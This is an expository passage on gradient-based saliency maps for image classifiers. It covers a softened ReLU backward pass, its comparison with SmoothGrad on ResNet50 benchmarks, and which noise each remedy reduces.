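Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, leave the network and its predictions unchanged and alter only the rule for sending the signal back. They replace the on/off switch of each ReLU with a gradual one such as

Φ(z/τ),

where z is the unit's weighted sum, Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u, and τ, here 0.6, sets how gradual the switch is. If z moves from −0.01 to 0.01, the ordinary slope jumps from 0 to 1, while the softened factor goes from about 0.493 to 0.507. They soften max pooling in a similar way, so that positions with slightly smaller values also receive some of the signal.

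The reasoning resembles that behind SmoothGrad. If small changes to the image make z vary around its current value like Gaussian noise with standard deviation τ, then Φ(z/τ) is the fraction of those changes for which the unit is on. One backward pass could then approximate the average gradient over many noisy copies of the image.

The approximation assumes that units switch independently. Suppose two units on a path always switch together and are on half the time. The path is then active half the time, but multiplying the two softened factors gives a quarter. Unlike SmoothGrad with enough samples, the softened pass also may not give the exact gradient of any function, because it combines softened switches with activations from the original network.

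Satkiewicz and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows four of their measures for ResNet50.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Softened backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 6.0 |
| Focus on the correct image region (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
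| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

Infidelity measures the difference between the score changes a map predicts and those that occur. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change found in a map when the image changes slightly. Low infidelity is only partly evidence of a better map, because a map with smaller values can have lower infidelity just by predicting smaller changes, unless one first rescales the maps to a common size.

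The method improved results in 46 of 60 comparisons across three networks and four ways of using the backward signal. It worsened them in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. The gains were less consistent for the vision transformer than for the two convolutional networks. In the transformer, the method treated the attention weights as fixed in the backward pass instead of softening them.

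One variant changed the image itself over several steps, following the softened signal for a chosen class. With "ostrich" as the target, this drew necks, beaks and feathers onto pictures that contained no ostrich, while following the ordinary gradient mostly added something resembling noise. This is striking evidence that the softened signal contains recognizable features of the class. But the added features show what would make an image more ostrich-like to the network, which may differ from what the network used to classify the original picture.

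### Which noise does each remedy reduce?

The remedies act on different senses of noise, even when the resulting maps look similarly clean.

| Remedy | Noise it acts on most directly |
|---|---|
| Spatial filter (FORGrad) | Graininess across pixels |
| Rectified Gradient | Graininess across pixels |
| SmoothGrad | Variation across inputs |
| Softened backward pass | Variation across inputs |
| Smoother activation function in training | Variation across inputs, and through it graininess |
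| Adversarial training | Variation across inputs and graininess |
| Averaging over separately trained networks | Variation across training runs |

A spatial filter does little to stop the gradient from changing between similar images, because the coarse part it keeps can change too. Muzellec and colleagues measured the distance between the maps of an image and a noisy copy. For ResNet50, filtering reduced this distance from 0.67 to 0.53, while SmoothGrad alone reduced it to 0.22. But SmoothGrad cannot remove grain that is the same at every nearby input, such as the checkerboard that a strided linear layer produces.

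Rectified Gradient lowered the total variation of maps in tests by Kim and colleagues, but its threshold could make the maps less stable across inputs. The threshold adds a second switch to each unit, so a tiny change in the image can push a unit's contribution across it and add or remove a whole part of the map.

SmoothGrad also modestly reduces variation across training runs. Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet images and compared the 500 most salient pixels for each test image. Their overlap scores imply that the two networks' raw gradients shared about 57 of these pixels, while the averaged gradients shared about 109, or just over a fifth.
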